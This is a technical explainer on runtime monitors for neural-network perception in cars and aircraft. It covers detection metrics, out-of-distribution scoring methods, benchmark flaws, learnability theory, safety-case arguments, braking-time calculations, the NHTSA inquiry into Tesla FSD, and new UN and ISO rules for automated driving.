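If errors are rare, most warnings are false even when the monitor is good. Suppose the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are wrong, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also warns on 999 of the 99,900 correct frames. Only 90 of its 1,089 warnings, or 8%, are right. In general, for an error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *a*,

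precision = d · e / ( d · e + a · (1 − e) )

For half the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09%, slightly below the error rate itself.

In the same example, the 98,911 frames without a warning contain ten errors, or about one in 9,900. That is about a tenth of the original rate of one in 1,000. If the monitor detected only 20% of errors, 80 would remain in the frames without a warning, or about one in 1,240 frames, which is hardly better than having no monitor.

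AUROC depends on neither the error rate nor the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how well one will work in a car. For example, a monitor that scores 90% of the errors above every correct frame and the other 10% below every correct frame has an AUROC of 0.9 and can catch 90% of the errors without a false alarm. A monitor that scores every error above 90% of the correct frames but below the remaining 10% also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no errors until its false-alarm rate reaches 10%.

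Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of foreign inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. But even a monitor with a perfect FPR95 of zero warns on 5% of familiar inputs at that threshold, which at ten frames a second is one warning every two seconds on average.

### From frames to driving time

The best false-alarm rate on Cheng's race track, 0.125%, works out to an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds at ten frames a second, or 45 an hour. These alarms are likely to cluster rather than occur at random, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the shadow of a bridge pushes a neuron out of its range in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If each disturbance lasts three seconds, or 30 frames, the 45 alarms come from only one or two events.

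Suppose engineers try to filter out false alarms by having the car react only after three warnings in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.00125³, or about one in 500 million, so the car would react wrongly about once every year and a half of continuous driving. If disturbances last three seconds, the filter would remove almost no false alarms and would delay the response to real errors.

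Missed errors cluster too, because a monitor that misses a strange object in one frame will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. A monitor that detects 90% of errors per frame would catch 99% within two frames only if the frames were independent. Clustering also makes the test results weaker evidence than the same number of independent frames would provide. At a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, 8,000 test frames contain ten false alarms, and all ten could come from one shadow. Engineers would learn more from counting separate events per hour of driving, over many drives.

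### Scores from softmax, temperature and distance

The simplest alternative to an activation monitor is to warn when the highest softmax value is low. This misses many unfamiliar images, as the digit classifier's confident answers about clothing showed. Temperature scaling tries to repair the score by dividing all class scores x_i by a constant *T* greater than 1 before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

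For the class scores 6, 2 and 1, the highest probability is 0.98 with *T* = 1 and 0.69 with *T* = 3. The predicted class stays the same, but the values spread out, which can make it easier to place a threshold between familiar and unfamiliar images. With *T* = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues filtered out a large part of the clothing images without losing performance on digits. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image that raises the network's confidence, on the theory that the increase is larger for familiar images.

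Mahalanobis distance uses the neuron values of a layer instead. For a vector *v* of values, with the training mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, it is

d(v) = √( (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) )

The matrix records which neurons usually rise and fall together. Suppose two neurons have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. A single box would probably accept both, since each value is only one standard deviation from its mean. Mahalanobis distance can therefore catch unusual combinations that a box misses, but its usual threshold assumes the values are Gaussian.

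No method consistently performs best in benchmarks that run many methods under the same conditions. *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguishes near-OOD images, which show new classes in a similar style, from far-OOD images, which also look obviously different. The table gives detection scores from *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), with 100 being perfect. ImageNet-1K is a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

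| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 89.5 |

Temperature scaling brings a small improvement everywhere. ODIN does better than plain softmax on the far images of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but worse on all the near ones. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Mahalanobis distance similarly helped most methods with far images and hurt them with near ones. On the road, an unknown kind of scooter among familiar bicycles is closer to the near case.

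The amount of training data can also change how detection methods rank. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) compared methods on 16 pairs of familiar and foreign data sets, once with the full training data and once with little. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 11 pairs in one setting and on six in the other.

Independent tests rarely compare activation monitors with these scores. In one that did, Guérin and colleagues compared the clustered boxes of Henzinger and colleagues with Mahalanobis distance, softmax and three other scores. The boxes caught the largest share of the network's errors but had no such advantage in detecting foreign images. The other five methods were helped by thresholds chosen for the best balance of detection rate and precision, which a car maker can find only with labelled examples. The comparison also supports leaving misclassified training images out when building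 a monitor. With simple boxes, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left precision at 68%.

### How tests mislead

Tests often use one foreign data set to represent everything unknown. Cheng and colleagues admit that their own demonstration did this, with clothing as the only foreign input to a digit classifier. Such a set can be very easy to recognise. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best of 21 methods accepted only 1.2% of 10,000 plant photographs while accepting 95% of familiar images. That score gives little indication of how well the method would detect a new vehicle on a familiar street.

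Tuning a detector on the out-of-distribution (OOD) images used to test it makes its results look even better. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, with the full training data, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance both improved when the researchers used OOD samples to choose the methods' settings, an option that a car maker doesn't have. In the journal version of *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that confusing terms and inconsistent data sets also make progress hard to measure.

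Other test flaws make monitors look worse than they are. Some "foreign" images contain known objects, so the test penalizes a monitor for correctly accepting them. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some widely used OOD sets show known classes. The paper itself describes the opposite mistake, in which the data used to build the monitor include a class that the test counts as foreign. The monitor then scores the class as familiar, and its scores can come out in reverse order.

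Driving tests have the same problem. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the data sets used in most studies of object detectors, including *BAM*. Up to 13% of the objects in the foreign test images belong to known classes. The labels apply to whole images, so if a car appears in an image labelled "foreign", the test counts a correct detection of the car as an error.

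Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes on foreign images and the monitor accepts 300 of them. The reported error is 30%. If 130 of the boxes contain known objects and the monitor rightly accepts 120 of these, the true error is 180 of the other 870 boxes, or 21%.

Wu and colleagues also found foreign objects, such as camels and penguins, in the supposedly familiar images used to set the threshold. With 1,000 boxes and a rejection limit of 5%, the monitor can reject at most 50. If 20 of the rejected boxes contain camels, those rejections are correct but still count toward the limit, so the threshold is more lenient than intended and the monitor misses more foreign objects.

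Besides cleaning the data, they train the detector to treat synthetic objects that resemble known ones as background. This cut a YOLO model's false detections of foreign objects by 91% on the driving data set BDD100K. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported an 88% reduction for the retrained detector together with a monitor.

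For a car, however, fewer false detections are not always an improvement. If a detector labels a deer on the road "pedestrian", the car can still brake for it. But if the detector has learned to treat the deer as background, it reports no object, and neither the car nor the monitor can react. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, therefore also counts the unknown objects that a detector misses.

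### Whether a monitor can learn to recognise the unknown

A monitor built only from familiar images has to detect unfamiliar ones, and better data sets cannot remove this difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when such detection is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 NeurIPS paper. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, produces classifiers that approach the best available one as the number of examples grows. The classifier has to sort familiar inputs into their classes and reject unfamiliar ones, and the algorithm has to succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

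A necessary condition is that for every share α of foreign inputs,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest error on familiar inputs + α · lowest error on foreign inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable only if one classifier can get as close as desired to the best result on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once. This can fail when the two kinds of input overlap. For example, a distant grey shape might be a familiar van or an unknown type of trailer. The classifier should accept the shape if it is a van and reject it if it is a trailer, but the training data do not show how common such trailers are. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable if any overlap is possible, unless the available classifiers are trivial.

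Even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer, is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^3072 different images. No team could collect enough data to benefit from the number being finite.

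The most practical result covers a finite number of familiar distributions, with inputs inside a bounded range. In this setting, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both the familiar inputs and every kind of foreign input under consideration. Fang and colleagues expect detection to work for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

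Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This is encouraging for the theory, but a car maker would still need to know how much data is enough for its own roads. The one-way guarantee of a comfort zone is unaffected, because it covers only the stored training patterns and not foreign images.

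### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor for each of the three questions on the same task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small YOLO detector on synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there, which happened on 20% of the images.

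The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was on a normal approach. The OOD monitor checked whether four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, were within their usual ranges in training. The third monitor was a box monitor, built from correct detections, on the detector's last layer before the output.

Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images. Converted to the usual rates, they are:

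| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD: position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD: image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 20% of the images, so a monitor that warned at random would have a precision of 20%. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better, so their warnings gave almost no information about whether the detector was wrong. They may still have done their own tasks well, because the aircraft can leave its normal approach while the detector still finds the runway. The box monitor's warnings were much more informative, but it missed four out of five errors.

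Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined benefit is close to the sum of their individual benefits. The figures support this only weakly. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but three monitors that rejected the same numbers of images independently and at random would have caught a little over 42%.

With medium or strong artificial defocus blur, the OOD monitor rejected every image. It therefore caught every error, but it also rejected the 58% of medium-blur images that the detector handled correctly, leaving the aircraft without a usable runway detector. The researchers consider this many rejections acceptable because such disturbances are rare.

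The box monitor did badly on the noisiest images, where the detector was wrong 82% of the time. It warned on 46% of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those it got wrong, probably because the detector often output no box when noise hid the runway, so the monitor had nothing to check and gave no warning. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before they reach the detector and using the box monitor for the rest, but they judge that monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

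## Using coverage, proofs and monitors in a safety case

The box monitor on the landing aircraft missed four out of five errors, and a data set with full pairwise coverage can still have no example of a pedestrian on a rainy night. Evidence with such gaps can still be useful in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues call it the most widely used way to show that a system meets its safety requirements. Developers must get the safety case approved before the system goes into service and maintain it for as long as the system operates.

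Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents such an argument as a diagram. The goal at the top is the claim the developers want to establish. A strategy explains how they split it into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a "solution", a piece of evidence such as a test result. The diagram also shows the assumptions each step relies on. An assessor can then check at each step whether the evidence is good and whether the smaller goals together establish the larger one.

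### The toolbox's argument

The top goal in the toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues is that the neural network functions correctly. The strategy splits this goal by the four phases of the life cycle, on the assumption that software and hardware have no faults:

| Phase | Goal | Evidence | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The data cover all operating scenarios | k-projection coverage, generated scenarios | – |
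| Training and validation | The network is right often enough in each scenario | success rate per scenario | – |
| Training and validation | Engineers understand its decisions | interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity | the network detects objects in images |
| Testing | It copes with known disturbances | perturbation loss | – |
| Testing | It obeys stated rules | formal verification | engineers can write their domain knowledge as precise rules |
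| Operation | The system warns when training data do not support a decision | activation-pattern monitor | – |

Another goal of data preparation is correct labels, but Cheng and colleagues name no evidence for it in the paper's text. They call the diagram simplified and possibly incomplete, and offer it as a basis for extensions.

Some of the assumptions need separate arguments. For example, Cheng and colleagues cite evidence in their tutorial that hardware faults can change a network's predictions. Most rules are harder to write down than the one about empty slots, so the proofs support only a small part of the claim that the network works correctly.

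The goal for operation doesn't quite fit under the top goal either, because a warning doesn't make the network correct. It helps only if the car responds in a way that prevents harm, which is a claim about the whole vehicle. Hodge and colleagues describe an approach in which engineers first set safety requirements for the vehicle, then analyse how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and derive that component's requirements from the analysis. A pedestrian detector might then have to detect a person early enough for the car to stop, which is easier to test than "functions correctly".

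The main evidence of practical use comes from Audi's highway component. The abstract of the toolbox paper says that a proprietary version helped "improve" the component's quality, while the introduction says only that it helped "understand" it. The paper reports no before-and-after error rates and no measured reduction in risk. Audi also helped fund the research, so this is a report from a joint project rather than an independent evaluation.

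### When all the evidence comes from one data set

Most of the six lines of support in the table can depend on the same images and labels, so one labeling error could affect several of them. For example, the labelers might never mark pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars.

- The coverage count records these images as scenes without a pedestrian.
- The network learns to ignore the hidden people.
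- The test counts its silence as correct.
- A monitor that checks detected objects has no box to check, and a second network trained to predict errors has learned that such frames contain none.

Coverage, proofs and monitors can all give good results that are wrong for the same reason. If three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a given fault, the fault gets past all three in 1 in 1,000 cases when they fail independently, but in 1 in 10 when they always fail together.

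A gap in the data affects the monitor differently from a wrong label. If construction zones are missing from both the list of conditions and the data, neither coverage nor the test will reveal the gap, but the monitor may warn because it has stored no similar patterns. However, the validation images used to set the monitor's threshold also lack construction zones, so the engineers don't know how often it would warn about one. An assume-guarantee proof adds no independent protection here, because it applies only while the monitor is correctly silent.

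Hodge and colleagues call for two separate data sets, only one of which is available during training, and for independent testers. This prevents a network from being tested on images it has memorised, but it doesn't remove a blind spot if both sets come from the same cars, cities and labelling instructions. A second team with its own recordings and instructions would provide better evidence, even with fewer images. For monitors, the team also needs data from outside the operational design domain (ODD). In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues consider such data important for designing monitors rigorously.

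### From a coverage percentage to a failure rate

No step in the toolbox's argument converts coverage into a probability of failure. A team can estimate that probability by combining the error rate in each situation with how common the situation is on the road:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of road encounters) · (miss rate in that situation)

Suppose that 90% of encounters with pedestrians happen on dry days, when the detector misses 0.1%, and 10% on wet nights, when it misses 2%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 1.05%, because wet nights would make up 50% of its encounters instead of 10%.

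The coverage percentage doesn't appear in this formula. Good coverage helps ensure that no important situation is missing from the sum, but the size of a gap depends on how often the missing situation occurs. A set that lacks 5% of all pairs might leave out situations that make up 0.01% of driving or 20% of it. If untested situations make up 1% of driving, the team can only say that they add between zero and one percentage point to the overall miss rate.

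Showing that a detector has a low miss rate in the tested situations also takes a lot of data. If it finds the pedestrian in all of *n* independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A perfect result on 100 images of a rare scenario supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%.

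### Certain guarantees and statistical evidence

The pattern monitor's one-way guarantee is a different kind of evidence. In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues contrast it with methods such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

Activation-pattern monitoring is useful to an assessor because anyone with the stored patterns and a recording of the drive can check whether each warning was justified. Hodge and colleagues judge that two alternatives, dropout and groups of separately trained networks, are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

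The monitor's guarantee covers activation patterns, so it doesn't by itself show that the monitor makes the car safer. To claim that, the team has to estimate statistically how many errors the monitor catches and how often it warns needlessly. The guarantee is good evidence that the monitor works as specified, but it can't replace a measured detection rate.

The later tutorial is somewhat more statistical. It calls for better estimates of how neuron values vary together, and it describes a method that predicts how the current drive will continue. The method uses calibration data to derive bounds within which a stated rule will hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A safety case can use δ directly. However, the method adds the assumption that the calibration drives resemble the current one, which Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

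### What the car does after a warning

The mildest response to a monitor's warning is to check the flagged object against another sensor, such as lidar. This is quick and does little harm if the warning is false, but it fails when the same fog or snow disturbs both sensors.

If warnings continue, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person to take over. Hodge and colleagues mention requests to a human operator and a safe fallback with reduced performance. They argue that a blurred road sign may need a different response from a sign the system has never seen. Getting closer may make the blurred sign readable, but it won't help the system recognize an unknown one.

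A handover is too slow for an immediate danger. If the driver of a level 3 car needs ten seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres using the same perception that triggered the warning. Stopping is also risky, especially in a motorway lane, so the safety case has to cover the response to a warning as well as the warning itself.

For a missed obstacle, the delay before the warning can decide whether the car stops in time. The distance it needs is

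d = v · n / f + v² / (2a)

where *v* is its speed, *n* the number of frames before the monitor warns, *f* the number of frames per second and *a* the deceleration. Suppose that a stationary car is 80 metres ahead when the detector should first have found it. The camera delivers ten frames a second, and the brakes achieve 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Road | Braking distance | Distance per frame | Frames the monitor can take |
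|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | dry | 56 m | 3 m | 7 |
| 30 m/s | wet | 90 m | 3 m | none |
| 20 m/s | dry | 25 m | 2 m | 27 |
| 20 m/s | wet | 40 m | 2 m | 20 |

At 30 metres per second on a dry road, a monitor that takes ten frames to issue a warning leaves only 50 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Waiting for three warnings in a row to filter out false alarms uses three of the seven frames available. Computing time and brake delay reduce the margin further.

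On the wet road, even an instant warning comes too late at the higher speed. The car has to slow down before an obstacle appears, so a monitor that detects heavy rain or glare early can be more useful than one that reacts to individual missed objects.

### The inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, fails to detect such conditions in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. This system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

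NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and has since identified the nine mentioned earlier. In those nine, FSD did not recognise that its view was impaired, or gave no alert, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

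Based on these documents, the crashes may reflect a failure to detect degraded perception, but this is not yet proven. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In its 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency still calls the defect "alleged".

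In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the same delays that determine the stopping distance. Tesla has to state how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD can't recognise at all and how the recognition works, for example through confidence scores or sensor monitoring. The public documents don't include this information, so we can't tell from this case whether an activation monitor would have warned sooner.

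### When warnings become frequent

Developers can also use warnings long after the drive to detect changes since validation. Suppose a monitor warned in 1% of separate road scenes during validation, and a fleet now reports warnings in 3% of 10,000 scenes. At the validation rate, the fleet would report about 100 warnings, and chance alone would rarely shift that count by more than 20 or 30, so 300 warnings mean that something has changed.

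Data can shift because of faults in the car as well as changes on the road. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and software that assumes the wrong unit of temperature among the causes. The pattern of warnings can help to find the cause. If they come from a single car, a dirty or loose camera is likely. If they come from every car in one city, the roads there may have new markings. A sudden rise across the whole fleet on the day of an update points to the software. Slow changes are harder to notice, so the developers have to compare warning rates over months as well as hours.

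If the roads have changed, the developers can label the flagged scenes, add them to the training data and retrain the network. They then have to rebuild the monitor, because retraining changes the activation patterns, and repeat any proofs for the new network. According to Hodge and colleagues, such warnings can also lead developers to revise the safety case itself.

Flagged scenes are a biased sample because they include only what the monitor could detect as unfamiliar. The developers should also label a random sample of scenes without warnings, or the new training data will leave out the errors that the monitor misses. Gaps in a fleet's records can also hide a problem. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA reports that limits in the company's internal data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified uniformly, and that the count of relevant crashes may therefore be too low.

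### What standards and UN rules require

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. The aim is to show that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, is acceptable. Counting combinations of conditions can help with scenarios that engineers are able to list, while field data and monitors may reveal others. ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, assurance arguments and measures during operation for systems that use machine learning. Neither standard closes the gap that Werling and colleagues found between the vehicle's risk and a component's performance figure.

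New UN rules follow the same general approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN Regulation is not yet final, because countries have six months to object to the draft, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, so the period runs until at least late January 2027.

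The rules require a safety case and an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's life cycle. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. A team that fills gaps in coverage with simulated images would therefore need evidence that the simulation resembles the road closely enough.

Safety monitoring has to continue after the vehicles are on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global proposal, lists virtual, track and road tests, followed by monitoring and reporting in service. This monitoring doesn't necessarily involve a monitor inside the neural network, and the summary mentions neither k-projection coverage nor activation patterns.

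A manufacturer could still submit such results as evidence, but it would have to justify their value. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The global draft also sets no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This lets manufacturers use new methods, but an authority then has to judge whether, say, 95% pair coverage supports the claim a manufacturer bases on it.

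In November 2026, the forum is due to consider more detailed guidance on applying the rules, which covers the structure of safety cases and monitoring in service. An earlier draft of the guidance was meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones. A separate UN working group on AI is compiling definitions, uses of AI in vehicles and literature on safety systems that already use AI. GlobalAutoRegs lists the group's reference document for the forum's June 2027 session.
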